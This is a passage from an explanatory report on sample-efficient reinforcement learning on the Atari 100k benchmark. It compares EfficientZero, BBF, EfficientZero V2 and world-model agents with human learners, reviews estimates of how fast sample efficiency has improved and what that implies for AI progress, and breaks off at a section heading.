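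That study has no such learning curves for Breakout, Boxing or Demon Attack, where EfficientZero did best. These games reward quick, accurate movement, and a person's progress might level off early. People probably learn much faster than the agent in some games, and the agent probably overtakes them within two hours in others.

### What people already know

People start a game already able to see and recognise objects, and they expect things to fall, block the way or be dangerous. The designers of Atari games relied on this knowledge. Toromanoff and colleagues give the example of River Raid, where the player flies over a river and can shoot fuel containers for points or fly over them to refuel. Shooting brings an immediate reward, and an agent that learns only from the score does not learn that the fuel would let it play for longer. EfficientZero starts with random weights and has to learn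 all this from the screen and the score.

Tsividis and colleagues used Frostbite to find out which kind of knowledge matters. One group of 63 people played a version with blurred birds, fish, crabs and clams, so they could see that something was there but not what it was. Another group of 72 read the original instruction manual before playing, and a third group of 72 watched an 86-second video of a good player.

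| Group | Average score in the first episode | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Normal game | 356 | 167 to 545 |
| Blurred objects | 417 | 216 to 618 |
| Watched a video | 1,144 | 683 to 1,605 |
| Read the manual | 1,848 | 1,144 to 2,552 |

Blurring the objects made no measurable difference. Recognizing a bird helps little, because the birds in Frostbite push the player around, unlike real birds. The manual and the video helped a lot, and players without them needed about five minutes to reach a score of 1,000. Tsividis and colleagues conclude that people's advantage comes from more general expectations. People assume that the world consists of objects with stable properties, quickly find out what each object does, and use that knowledge to plan. If this is right, people also learn a model of the game, but they start with a good idea of what kind of model to look for.

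The experiment does not remove all the specific knowledge, though. Players could still recognise the water, the ice floes and the igloo, and guessing that falling into icy water is bad is much easier than learning it by dying. The intervals are also wide enough that the blurring could have had a moderate effect.

### What the agent does between moves

The two hours also exclude the steps the agent simulates. Its searches call the learned model about 18 billion times, and each call simulates one environment step. At Atari's normal speed, that many steps would take about 39 years.

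Someone who played Pong for two hours and then spent decades replaying them mentally, imagining what would have happened after other moves, might also play very well. Most people would hesitate to say that this player had learned the game in two hours. But nobody knows how much people rehearse in their heads without noticing, so there is no human figure to compare with the 39 years.

One reply is that only the result counts, so an agent shouldn't be marked down for going through billions of imagined moves just because people can't. This is convincing when real experience is scarce, as in robotics and health care, where replacing trials with computation is clearly desirable. A training run takes 28 GPU-hours, which is little compared with years of trials on a real machine. The same reply also defends human players, since drawing on a lifetime of prior knowledge is a legitimate way to get good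 at a game quickly.

The reply is weaker when the result is used as evidence that machines now learn as people do, or as efficiently in general. Imagined play can make up for missing experience only where the model is accurate, and the model learns from the same two hours of play. The scores are consistent with this. EfficientZero scored far above the human tester in Breakout, where rewards come early and often. In Private Eye, with the same network, number of updates and amount of search, it never found more than the first few points.

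## Whether fast learning needs a model and search

EfficientZero learns far faster than the agents before it, but Ye and colleagues' ablations suggest that searching with a learned model does not explain this speed well. When they removed only the consistency loss, the agent fell behind SPR, which does not search. A model can also help an agent in ways besides choosing moves. Training the model gives the network more to learn from each step, and the agent can practise in games that the model simulates. Since 2021, researchers have built fast learners that use the model in only some of these ways.

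### The replay buffer as a model

Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides had already questioned the need for a learned model in *When to Use Parametric Models in Reinforcement Learning?* (2019). They pointed out that a replay buffer is itself a kind of model. If the agent moved left at a stored moment of Breakout, the buffer contains the exact screen and reward that followed, while a learned model can only predict them. An agent that uses its model only to revisit situations and actions like those it has stored could use the buffer instead and avoid the model's errors. A learned model has an advantage only for actions the agent did not take, where its predictions are least reliable.

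Their evidence was data-efficient Rainbow, which roughly matched SimPLe without any imagined play. This showed that replay could equal a weak model, but it didn't test replay against a good one. Two years later, EfficientZero's median score was more than seven times SimPLe's.

### BBF: no search

Schwarzer and colleagues built BBF (*Bigger, Better, Faster*) to find out how an agent can use a large network when data is scarce. They started from SR-SPR, a version of SPR with periodic resets, and replaced its three convolutional layers with a 15-layer residual network whose layers are four times the usual width. Like DQN, BBF plays the action with the highest estimated value, without looking ahead.

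A larger network does not help by itself. SR-SPR's score peaks at one to two times the normal width and then collapses. BBF's score rises up to four times the normal width and stays about the same at eight. Several changes to the training make this possible:

- BBF makes eight updates per environment step. Every 40,000 updates, or 5,000 steps of play, it resets its last layers completely and moves the earlier ones halfway towards random values. SR-SPR moved the earlier layers only a fifth of the way.
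- After each reset, the value targets start with ten recorded rewards and shrink to three over the next 10,000 updates. Long targets help the network relearn quickly, and short ones then reduce the error that long targets leave behind.
- Over the same 10,000 updates, the discount factor rises from 0.97 to 0.997. A reward 100 steps away therefore counts for 0.05 of an immediate one just after a reset and 0.74 later.
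- Weight decay shrinks the network's parameters slightly at every update, which limits overfitting.
- A target network, which is a slowly moving average of the main network, provides the value estimates for the targets. Several earlier agents on the benchmark had dropped it as unnecessary.

Schwarzer and colleagues tested these parts by removing them one at a time, with 15 runs per game. Fixed targets of three or ten rewards did worse than the shrinking ones, and a fixed discount did worse than the rising one. Weight decay helped more at eight updates per step than at two. The target network had made only a modest difference to SR-SPR but was critical with the larger network. The team had designed BBF on the 26 games of Atari 100k, so they repeated the tests on 29 other Atari games, where BBF's components generally helped even more.

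BBF's interquartile mean (IQM) is 1.045, compared with 1.020 for EfficientZero. That difference is too small to rank them, given only three runs per game for EfficientZero. BBF's figure is reliable because it comes from 50 runs per game. BBF has the higher mean (2.25 to 1.94), while EfficientZero has the higher median (1.09 to 0.92) and beats the human tester in 14 games to BBF's 12. BBF's score hardly changed with sticky actions.

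BBF takes about six hours per game on one GPU. Schwarzer and colleagues report that EfficientZero takes about 8.5 hours on four GPUs and 512 CPU cores, so BBF needs less than a quarter of the GPU time. Much of the saving comes from leaving out the billions of model calls that EfficientZero makes when searching old positions.

BBF has a small model, though. It inherits SPR's self-prediction task, and its score dropped substantially when Schwarzer and colleagues removed this task. They call the resemblance to EfficientZero's consistency loss "a striking commonality". Learning to predict the next hidden states matters a great deal in both agents, but only EfficientZero uses the predictions to choose moves.

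### EfficientZero V2: a better search

BBF reaches EfficientZero's level without search, but a better search might take an agent further. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu et al., 2024) redesigned the search for tasks with many continuous controls, such as moving the joints of a simulated body, where the original EfficientZero's five settings per control would give far too many combinations.

EfficientZero V2's policy is a bell curve for each control, and the network outputs its centre and width. At the root of the search, the program draws 16 actions, some from the policy and the rest from a flatter version of it that includes less likely actions. It then compares them by the Gumbel method's sequential halving, with 32 simulations in total. Let $A$ be the set of all sampled actions and $A_1$ those drawn from the policy. The best action in the whole set is at least as good as the average of any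 part of it:

$$\max_{a \in A} q(a) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{|A_1|}\sum_{a \in A_1} q(a)$$

The right-hand side, averaged over the random draws, equals the policy's expected value, so playing the best sampled action is on average at least as good as following the policy. This still holds when the flatter samples are included, because adding candidates never lowers the maximum. As with the original Gumbel method, the argument depends on the search's values being correct.

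The other main change concerns stale value targets. EfficientZero uses fewer recorded rewards as play gets older but always keeps at least one. For older play, V2 uses none. It searches again from the stored screen and takes the average over the $N$ simulations:

$$\hat{V}(s_0) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(\sum_{t=0}^{H_n-1}\gamma^t \hat{r}_t + \gamma^{H_n}\hat{v}_{H_n}\right)$$

Here $H_n$ is the depth of simulation $n$, each $\hat{r}$ is a predicted reward, and $\hat{v}$ is the network's value for the leaf. A bad move in an old game cannot affect this target, and it takes no additional computation because the same search produces the policy target. But it depends on the model's accuracy, and Wang and colleagues derived an upper bound on its error that grows with the errors in the predicted states, rewards and values. V2 therefore uses ordinary five-step targets for the first 40,000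 training steps, and after that for the newest 20,000 steps of play. This restriction may explain why V2 benefits from a target without recorded rewards, even though such a target had lowered MuZero's median.

Wang and colleagues report that EfficientZero V2 reaches a mean of 2.428 and a median of 1.286 on Atari 100k with 16 simulations per search, a third as many as EfficientZero uses. However, the 26 game scores in their table give a mean of 2.68 and a median of 1.23. On both sets of figures, V2 is ahead of EfficientZero and BBF. It beats the human tester in 15 games but scores zero in Freeway.

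They also ran V2 on 40 control tasks with three runs each. The maximum score is about 1,000.

| Input | Environment steps | EfficientZero V2 | DreamerV3 | Best other agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact measurements (20 tasks) | 50,000 or 100,000 | 723 | 517 | TD-MPC2, 741 |
| Images (20 tasks) | 100,000 or 200,000 | 726 | 499 | CURL, 437 |

When the input is images, V2 is clearly the best. When the input is exact measurements, it is about level with TD-MPC2, which also plans with a learned model but compares whole sequences of actions instead of growing a tree. TD-MPC2 predicts 9,216 future states for each decision, compared with 32 for V2. With more data, V2's lead over the other agents narrows.

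Wang and colleagues' ablations compare EfficientZero V2's search with other searches. With eight simulations, V2's search beat Sampled MuZero's search with 50. The ablations show that a better search improves results, but every version used search, so they don't show how much V2 would lose without any.

### Learning inside an imagined game

A third family of agents uses the model mainly to practise. Mete, Sheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic World Models*, describe the cycle that these agents repeat. The agent plays the real game with its current policy and stores the results. It trains its model, which researchers in this field call a world model, on the stored play. Then it trains the policy entirely on sequences that the model generates. When the agent plays, the policy network acts directly, with no lookahead. SimPLe worked in roughly this way in 2019, and newer agents differ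 mainly in what the model predicts:

- DreamerV3 (2023) compresses each screen into a hidden state, predicts the next hidden states with a recurrent network, and learns to reconstruct the screen from them. It uses the same settings for Atari as for very different tasks.
- IRIS (2022), STORM (2023) and TWISTER (2025) use transformers, the type of network behind large language models, to predict the sequence.
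- Simulus (2025) turns each screen into a grid of tokens, where each token is the nearest match in a learned list of visual codes, and predicts the tokens of the next screen.
- DIAMOND (2024) generates the next screen as an image with a diffusion model, which starts from noise and removes it in steps. This preserves small visual details, but training takes about 150 hours per game on a consumer GPU, compared with about four and a half for DreamerV3.

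Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) ran or collected results for several of these agents in *From Observations to Events*, with an IQM of 0.521 for DreamerV3, 0.641 for DIAMOND and 0.913 for Simulus. Mete and colleagues say that search agents, which use more computation, often beat imagination agents, and they give poor exploration as one reason.

Their explanation is the same as in the example of the key in the courtyard, that the agent's own play never exposes the model's mistake. Mete and colleagues therefore give the model a slight bias towards optimism. An extra term in its training raises the probability of imagined transitions that turned out better than expected and lowers that of the others. The agent then tries actions that might work, and real play corrects the model if they don't. This raised DreamerV3's mean score on Atari 100k from 97.5% to 152.7%, averaged over ten runs. With 40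 million steps, the optimistic version nearly doubled DreamerV3's score in Private Eye but only matched it in Montezuma's Revenge.

Peng and colleagues worked on a different weakness. The background can dominate the model's training, as Kaiser and colleagues had found with SimPLe. Peng and colleagues' program marks the pixels where something unusual has happened, and the model has to predict these events as well as the screen. When nearly the whole screen changes at once, for example in a new room, the program switches off the event loss. Adding this method to Simulus raised its Breakout score from 153 to 237 and its IQM from 0.913 to 1.004.

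Token models also have trouble keeping track of objects. They usually predict all the tokens of the next screen at once, so if a creature is equally likely to step left or right, the model may draw it in both places or in neither. *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models* (Kim, Sun and colleagues, 2026) added a step after the prediction. For each position on the new screen, this step uses a standard optimisation method to choose between copying a token from the previous screen and generating a new one, and each old token can be copied only once. The step raised the share of next screens predicted entirely correctly on Craftax-Classic from 47% to 51%, and raised Simulus's IQM on Atari 100k from 0.990 to 1.092.

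### Training a new policy in a frozen model

If these agents learn quickly because their learned models simulate the game well, a new policy should also be able to learn inside those models. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) tested this on five agents. The researchers trained each agent normally on 100,000 steps of Pong. They then froze its final model, trained a new policy from scratch inside it with the agent's own learning method, and tested that policy in the real game. Scores in Pong run from −21 to 21.

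| Agent | Agent's own policy | New policy trained in the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

Four of these agents had nearly mastered Pong, yet none of the new policies could win. The models had produced consistent games with the agents' own policies, but when the researchers let an unrelated Pong player, trained in the real game, play inside them, the ball vanished or reversed direction in mid-air, a paddle disappeared, and in one model the paddle did not respond properly to the player's actions.

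The extended test covered all 26 games for every agent except DIAMOND, which would have taken too long. The new policies did worse than the agents' own policies in 23 games for DreamerV3, 22 for TWISTER, 22 for Simulus and all 26 for STORM. The results come from one training run per agent and game, and some probably have causes besides an inaccurate model. The new STORM policy scored zero in 13 games, including Crazy Climber, where random play earns about 10,800 points. A policy that does so much worse than random play has probably got stuck repeating some useless action.

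The researchers suggest that the model gives the agent extra practice close to what it is already doing. As the agent keeps playing the real game, each round of new data corrects the model where the current policy needs it. A new policy behaves very differently at first and gets no such corrections. To test this, they froze the models at various points and let the original policy go on learning. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, TWISTER got somewhat worse, Simulus did not, and STORM showed no clear pattern. The explanation is therefore at best partial, though it fits He and colleagues' finding that MuZero's model was also most accurate for the agent's own current play.

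The ball's small size is again part of the problem in Pong. When the researchers gave more weight to errors around the ball, policies trained in four of the five frozen models improved by 6 to 12 points, but all the policies still lost on average.

A fixed model can be good enough if it learns from better data. Jooyeon Kim (2026), in *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models for Atari*, first trained an expert for each game with PPO, using hundreds of millions of real steps. The expert then played 100,000 steps. Its actions were all random at the start, but the random share fell as it played, to 40% after 1,000 steps and 20% after 10,000. Kim trained a transformer model on this play, then trained a new policy inside the model. In the real game, the new policy reached a median of 77% of the expert's score, counting random play as 0%. It did better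 than the expert in Amidar, Gopher and Seaquest.

The result suggests that 100,000 steps can be enough to learn a usable simulation if they include good play as well as mistakes. It does not count as two-hour learning, however, because the expert needed far more practice to find the good situations in the data, and an agent on Atari 100k has to find them itself.

### Bigger models and one agent for every game

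Kim mainly asked whether bigger models help when data is this limited. For each game, Kim trained models with between 2 and 96 layers (about 6 million to 300 million parameters) on the same 100,000 steps and checked their predictions on separate data. Larger models predicted better in 12 games, including Assault and Road Runner, and size made no difference in six. In another six, including Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, larger models overfitted and predicted worse. In Pong and Q*bert, predictions got worse as model size first increased, but the largest model predicted best.

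Kim then trained a single model on all 26 games at once, with up to 1.2 billion parameters. Once the model was large enough to fit its training data, making it bigger never made it worse at any game, probably because the variety of games makes any one of them harder to memorise. However, a model of the same size trained on a single game still predicted that game better.

In *Mixture-of-World Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one complete agent on all 26 games, with 100,000 steps in each. Training STORM on all the games together without changes failed. Their version uses a separate image encoder for each group of similar games and processes each game with a few of 12 specialised transformers, followed by a shared one. The agent also receives a label that identifies the game. Its mean score was 110.4%, close to the 114.2% of 26 separately trained STORM agents, and it needed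 half the storage. Its score was still well below the 194% of EfficientZero's 26 separate networks.

### The best scores on Atari 100k

The table lists results on the 26 games, where 1 is the human tester's level.

| Agent | How it uses a model | IQM | Mean | Median | Runs per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero (2021) | Tree search | 1.02 | 1.94 | 1.09 | 3 |
| BBF (2023) | Training task only | 1.045 | 2.25 | 0.92 | 50 |
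| EfficientZero V2 (2024) | Tree search | about 1.26 | 2.43 | 1.29 | — |
| DIAMOND (2024) | Imagined practice | 0.64 | 1.46 | 0.37 | 5 |
| Simulus (2025), run by Peng and colleagues | Imagined practice | 0.913 | 1.61 | 0.74 | 5 |
| Simulus with event prediction (2026) | Imagined practice | 1.004 | 1.82 | 0.77 | 5 |
| Simulus with token copying (2026) | Imagined practice | 1.092 | — | — | 5 |

The IQM of 1.26 for EfficientZero V2 is an estimate from its average score in each game, because an exact IQM requires scores from the separate runs. The same method gives 1.04 for EfficientZero and 1.08 for BBF, slightly above their actual values, so V2 is probably still ahead of the newer agents.

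Two of the 2026 papers claim records that depend on which agents they compare against. Kim and colleagues describe token copying as the new state of the art, but their Atari table includes only agents that learn from imagined play. Peng and colleagues call their agent the first model-based one with a superhuman IQM, but they deliberately left out search agents, and EfficientZero had already reached an IQM of 1.02 in 2021.

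Small differences between papers also mean little, even when the protocols match. Peng and colleagues and Kim and colleagues each trained Simulus five times per game and tested it on 100 episodes, but one group got an IQM of 0.913 and the other got 0.990. The 0.077 gap is nearly as large as the gain from event prediction (0.091) or token copying (0.102), so only comparisons within one paper can show that these additions help. DreamerV3's mean also varies between papers, from 0.97 in Mete and colleagues' runs to 1.15 in Peng and colleagues'.

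No agent in the table is close to human level in every game. In Private Eye, where the tester scored 69,571, BBF averaged 41 points, while EfficientZero V2 and Simulus with event prediction each averaged 100.

### What the fast learners share

These agents all reuse their experience to a similar extent. EfficientZero draws each stored step about 307 times. BBF makes eight updates per step with 32 samples each, and EfficientZero V2 makes one with 256, so both draw each step 256 times on average. With its standard Atari 100k settings, DreamerV3 also trains its model on each step 256 times, then trains its policy further in imagined games.

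They all also train by predicting what comes next, whether hidden states, tokens or whole screens. The evidence for prediction is the strongest, because removing it badly hurt both BBF and EfficientZero, which choose their actions in completely different ways. But heavy reuse and prediction are not enough by themselves, since DreamerV3 has both and its IQM is about half of BBF's. The best agents also limit overfitting and outdated targets. BBF uses resets and shrinking targets, and the EfficientZero agents search old positions again.

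Agents can learn quickly without search, but search seems to matter a lot in certain games. The table compares scores after 100,000 steps.

| Game | Human tester | MuZero | EfficientZero | EfficientZero V2 | BBF | Simulus with event prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 8,503 | 1,734 | 25,558 | 61,810 | 3,946 | 1,590 |
| Q*bert | 13,455 | 3,952 | 13,782 | 16,058 | 4,447 | 3,649 |
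| Kangaroo | 3,035 | 63 | 724 | 1,887 | 6,615 | 7,570 |
| Chopper Command | 7,388 | 1,350 | 1,117 | 1,197 | 7,549 | 3,446 |
| Frostbite | 4,335 | 255 | 296 | 1,136 | 2,385 | 580 |

In Asterix and Q*bert, both EfficientZero agents score at least three times as much as the agents without search. MuZero also searches but does no better than BBF in these games, so the advantage seems to need both search and a model trained to match real screens. In the other three games, BBF beats every agent that searches, and Simulus does too in Kangaroo. The agents also differ in network size, resets and exploration, so it is hard to attribute any single score to search. A direct test would train EfficientZero V2 with and without its search on the same two hours of play.

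## How fast sample efficiency has improved

DQN trained on 925 hours of play per game in 2015, and EfficientZero reached roughly the same level with two hours in 2021. To turn such a comparison into a rate of progress, researchers must either fix a score and count the experience each new agent needs to reach it, or fix the amount of experience and compare the scores.

*Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) estimates two rates of progress on the standard set of 57 Atari games. The experience needed to match DQN's median score halved every 11 months, while the best median score after 200 million frames doubled only every 23 months.

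The gap arises because scores usually grow more slowly than experience. Suppose an agent's score after $E$ frames is

$$S = \sqrt{kE}$$

where $k$ is its sample efficiency. Doubling $k$ halves the frames needed for any given score, but it raises the score at a fixed number of frames by only 41%. The score doubles once $k$ has doubled twice, which is close to the ratio between Dorner's two figures. Real learning curves are less regular than this.

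One measure can show progress when the other shows none. LASER (2019) set a model-free record at 200 million frames, but it was no faster than older agents at reaching the scores Dorner used as thresholds, because its learning curve was unusually straight and it gained little early on.

Dorner prefers to fix a score and compare how many frames agents need to reach it, because "half as many frames" is often easier to interpret than "twice the score". The result then depends on the score chosen.

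### Where the factor of 500 comes from

EfficientZero used 400,000 frames, 500 times fewer than DQN's 200 million, which amounts to about nine doublings in sample efficiency. The two papers came out about 81 months apart, so sample efficiency doubled about every nine months.

In the comparison by Ye and colleagues, EfficientZero's scores only roughly match DQN's, with a higher median but a lower mean.

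A bigger problem is that DQN trained for 200 million frames, which may be much longer than it needed. Schwarzer and colleagues write that BBF roughly matches DQN with 500 times less data, but also that two hours of BBF roughly match 256 hours of DQN, a factor of only 128. Both can be true if DQN's score barely changed after 256 hours, in which case its remaining 670 hours of training inflate the factor of 500.

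Much of the gain also came early. *Rainbow* (2017) reports that its agent matched DQN's best median score after 7 million frames. That is a 29-fold gain in under three years, or a doubling every seven months. The remaining gain, about 17-fold, took another four years, or a doubling every year. The split is approximate because Rainbow's figure covers 57 games and EfficientZero's covers 26.

### How much was tuning

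DQN's designers had little reason to save frames, since simulating them takes little compute. Kielak (2020), in *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency*, updated DQN's network after every step instead of every fourth and shortened a few schedules to match. In games such as Pong and Hero, this version matched DQN's usual results with 5–10% of the usual data, a 10- to 20-fold improvement without any new method.

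Kielak then ran Rainbow on the 26 games of Atari 100k. With its standard settings, Rainbow did worse than random play in 12 of them. With eight updates per step, 32 times its normal rate, it beat SimPLe in half of the games, and its median score was more than ten percentage points higher. It trained in under a day on eight processor cores, whereas SimPLe took more than three weeks. Kielak argued that practising in a simulated game had helped SimPLe mainly by giving it more learning updates per real step than its competitors were allowed.

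Van Hasselt and colleagues had reached a similar result with data-efficient Rainbow. They updated the network after every step, used 20 recorded rewards in each value target instead of three, and started learning after 1,600 steps instead of 20,000. The retuned agent matched SimPLe's median after 70,000 steps and exceeded it by about 25% after 100,000. They had not tuned the settings extensively and expected further tuning to help.

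Dorner credits this retuning with a more than tenfold gain in sample efficiency, and sees it as a sign more of renewed interest in learning from little data than of conceptual progress. But the gain applies to low scores. Data-efficient Rainbow's median score after 100,000 steps was about 0.19, a fifth of DQN's final level, so tuning old agents does not explain how EfficientZero reached that level. The factor of 500 comes from new methods, much more computation per frame, and a baseline that nobody had tried to make sample-efficient.

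### Dorner's doubling times

Dorner collected published learning curves and recorded how many frames each agent needed to reach a fixed score. Dorner treated the lowest number so far at each publication date as the state of the art, then fitted an exponential curve to these values to estimate the doubling time of sample efficiency. Papers that set no record still counted as data points, so periods of stagnation lengthened the estimated doubling time.

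| Tasks | Fixed score | Doubling time of sample efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 57 Atari games | DQN's median | 11 months |
| 57 Atari games | Medians of three improved versions of DQN | 10, 15 and 18 months |
| Simulated bodies, exact measurements as input | Various | 5 to 24 months, average 11 |
| Simulated bodies, images as input | Various | 4 to 9 months, average 5 |

Over the same years, the largest projects increased their frame use even faster, from 200 million per game to 90 billion, doubling every seven months. The best median score with no limit on frames doubled every 12 months, about twice as fast as the best median score at 200 million frames. Dorner attributes roughly half of the headline progress on Atari to agents playing more.

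The estimates have several weaknesses:

- The published learning curves often stop short of the scores that the same papers report. The shortfall is large for DQN, which makes its level easier to match and may exaggerate later progress.
- Progress was uneven. Sample efficiency hardly improved in 2016, and the record set in 2018 still stood in 2020.
- Dorner could not retune the older agents, whose designers had cared less about saving data.
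- The counts cover only the final training run. Frames spent on finding good settings do not appear in them.
- The benchmark for learning control from images dates from 2018, so its very short doubling times rest on about two years of results.

Later agents can be used to check the trend. At one doubling every 11 months, sample efficiency at DQN's level should have grown 165-fold by the time EfficientZero appeared. EfficientZero's 500-fold gain is three times that, or about a year and a half ahead of the trend, but it was measured on the 26 easier games. BBF allows a fairer comparison because Schwarzer and colleagues also ran it on 55 games with sticky actions, where it too roughly matched DQN with a five-hundredth of the data. BBF came out in 2023, about 100 months after DQN, when the trend predicts a 545-fold gain. This is a single data point, and an earlier agent might have done as well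 on the full set, but Dorner's 11-month doubling time held up well for at least two years after publication.

### Progress since 2021

Sample efficiency has improved at very different rates since then, depending on the target. Agent57 (2020), the first agent to beat the human benchmark in all 57 games, needed nearly 80 billion frames per game. A successor achieved the same result in 2022 with 200 times fewer frames. That is one doubling in efficiency every four months, though from a very inefficient starting point.

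Schwarzer and colleagues measured how much play agents need to reach an IQM of 1 on the 26 games. BBF needs a fifth as much as its predecessor, SR-SPR, and at most a sixteenth as much as DQN or Rainbow. After training on 55 games for a million steps, BBF matched the score Rainbow reaches after 20 million. The improvement is therefore much smaller than a factor of several hundred when BBF is compared with a stronger agent at a higher score.

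Progress at a fixed two hours of play has slowed sharply. The IQM on Atari 100k rose from 0.38 for SPR in 2020 to 1.02 for EfficientZero a year later, but only to about 1.26 for EfficientZero V2 in 2024. At the 2021–2024 pace, the IQM would take about eight years to double. In November 2026, *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* still used the three-year-old BBF as a baseline. Its combined agent, MeanQ-BBF, scored 1,205 in Alien and 292 in Amidar. BBF scored 1,092 and 214, and the human tester scored 7,128 and 1,720.

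There seems to be no later study like Dorner's. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) still relies on Dorner's figures in its summary of reinforcement learning.

*EdgeBench* (2026) measures how much AI agents built on large language models improve their results during two hours of work on a task. On 18 tasks, this gain grew about eightfold between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and a fit to the best models gives a doubling time of about three months. Newer models improved their results on a larger share of attempts, so the trend is not only due to more attempts. However, these models have already learned from enormous amounts of text, and the benchmark limits working time instead of steps of play. This doubling time therefore cannot extend Dorner's series, which follows agents that start from nothing.

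### The forecast about 20 minutes of play

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers in May and June 2016. They asked 33 of them when AI would be able to "outperform human novices on 50% of Atari games after only 20 minutes" of play, with no game-specific knowledge. The median answer was 6.6 years, or about the start of 2023. According to AI Impacts, a milestone counted as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could reach it within a year if it chose to.

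Whether AI has reached this milestone depends on who counts as a novice, which the question leaves undefined. If EfficientZero's scores rose in a straight line, its median after twenty minutes (18,000 steps) would be about 0.2, a fifth of the tester's level. A complete beginner may well play worse than that. In Tsividis and colleagues' study, people's first episodes of Frostbite averaged 7% of the tester's level.

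If a novice is someone who has also had 20 minutes of practice, the milestone is much harder to reach, because players in that study reached the tester's level within 15 minutes in three of four games. BBF needs about 100,000 steps to bring its IQM to human level, so by this definition the milestone is probably still unmet. Neither the EfficientZero paper nor the BBF paper compares its agent with novices.

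The researchers who run these surveys also treat the question as unsettled. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) lists two milestones from the 2016 survey that AI had reached by January 2022: winning at poker and beating the tester in all Atari games. This milestone is not on that list, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) put the same question to a new group.

The forecast about final scores, by contrast, was too late. In 2016 the median answer for beating professional testers in all Atari games was 8.8 years, or early 2025, and Agent57 did it in March 2020. (*Forecasting AI Progress* combines the same answers differently and gives late 2033.) Agent57 used an enormous amount of play, which the question's wording allowed. Respondents expected a much longer wait, a median of 17.6 years, for a program that could beat the best Go players after playing only as many games as those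 players had. Grace and colleagues put a top player's lifetime total at about 50,000 games, around a hundredth of what AlphaGo Zero played.

### A forecast after EfficientZero

A detailed public forecast, posted online in late 2021 shortly after EfficientZero appeared, predicted that sample efficiency would improve by at least another 25% after about six months and at least 100% by the end of two years, even if the results were not made public. The reasoning was that EfficientZero had combined three fairly simple changes, all close to existing methods, so there should be plenty more such improvements to find.

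A little over a year later, the forecaster judged the prediction wrong so far, because EfficientZero still held the record. When the two years ended in late 2023, the main challenger was BBF, whose mean was only 16% higher than EfficientZero's. EfficientZero V2's mean, reported in 2024, was 25% higher than EfficientZero's, a gain the forecaster had expected by mid-2022. These are gains in score, and the forecaster did not specify whether the prediction was about score or experience. Doubling efficiency in terms of experience would require an agent that matches EfficientZero's results after one hour of play, and neither paper reports one.

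The same forecast included a prediction that researchers would move on to agents that handle many different tasks, which the forecaster later counted as correct. DreamerV3 is one such agent. This shift may partly explain why progress on Atari slowed.

### Why the trend has to end

If sample efficiency improved by another factor of 500, an agent would have 800 frames to learn a game, which is about 13 seconds of play and 200 decisions. Suppose a game gives its first reward only after two particular joystick actions in a row. With 18 actions there are 324 possible pairs, and 200 decisions contain at most 199 of them, so an agent that knew nothing about the game could not try them all. In many games the first reward takes far more than two actions to reach.

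Dorner makes the same point with a simulated walking task. If the trend there continued, within six and a half years an agent would reach a fairly good score from a single step of experience, which is almost certainly impossible.

Agents that learn from scratch will probably run into difficulty well before that. People need only 15 minutes in some games, but they draw on a lifetime of knowledge. Matching them would take a sevenfold gain in sample efficiency, or just under three doublings. If efficiency had doubled every 11 months after EfficientZero, agents would have reached that level by mid-2024, but no agent on the benchmark has shown that it can.

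Larger networks offer only part of the remaining gain in sample efficiency. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023) extrapolates learning curves to a network of unlimited width. In the space-shooting game StarPilot, such a network would need about half as many steps as the largest real one to reach the same performance. In the strategy game Dota 2, by a crude estimate, a person would need 50 to 500 hours to play as well as the unlimited network does after 5 billion steps, which would make the person 100 to 1,000 times more sample-efficient.

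Agents have more room to improve on the games they still cannot play. An agent that learned Private Eye in two hours would barely raise the median score and would not change a measure based on matching DQN's score. Dorner accepts that solving a new task may be a greater advance in sample efficiency than learning an old one faster, but doubling times do not capture such an advance because there is no earlier number of frames to compare with.

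## What data efficiency implies for the pace of AI capabilities

Many forecasts of AI progress extrapolate the amount of computation that goes into training the largest systems. When EfficientZero appeared in 2021, some commentators took it as a reason to expect faster progress than such forecasts allow for. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In many fields, AI systems learn slowly because real experience is scarce or expensive.
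2. Better algorithms can get around that scarcity on modest hardware, so a large advance can come suddenly, without a rise in spending on computation to announce it.
3. Methods that work in games also work elsewhere.
4. AI capabilities can therefore advance faster than trends in computation suggest.

### Where experience is scarce

Nobody can run a physical robot faster than real time. DQN's 925 hours of play per game would take one robot 38 days of nonstop operation, and MuZero's 20 billion frames would take more than ten years. The play EfficientZero is allowed would take no more than an afternoon. If its results carried over to physical machines, researchers could use trial and error to teach robots many things that now take too long to learn that way.

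Atari gives an agent several advantages that a robot lacks, though. The simulator pauses while EfficientZero runs its 50 simulations, but a robot that makes 15 decisions a second has 67 milliseconds for each and keeps moving while it plans. A lost game restarts automatically, while someone may have to pick up a robot that has fallen over. Random actions early in training are also harmless in Breakout, but on a robot they can damage the machine or injure people nearby.

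Ye and colleagues ran their control tests in simulation, as Wang and colleagues did with the 40 tasks for EfficientZero V2. Those tests show that an agent can learn to control a simulated body from images in about 100,000 steps, but simulated joints don't wear out as a real robot's do. Hubert and colleagues' results also call for caution, since Sampled MuZero's score on the humanoid task collapsed when they made the delays, noise and missing information more severe.

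Experience is plentiful in some important fields, including programming. In a 2026 paper, Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, and colleagues describe coding as a kind of game with clear rules, well-defined goals and immediate feedback from tests, according to *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game*, a summary by NYU's Tandon School of Engineering. AI systems do well at coding because they have had so much training on it. A more sample-efficient algorithm would therefore help most in fields such as robotics and medicine, and much less in programming.

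### A sudden advance on cheap hardware

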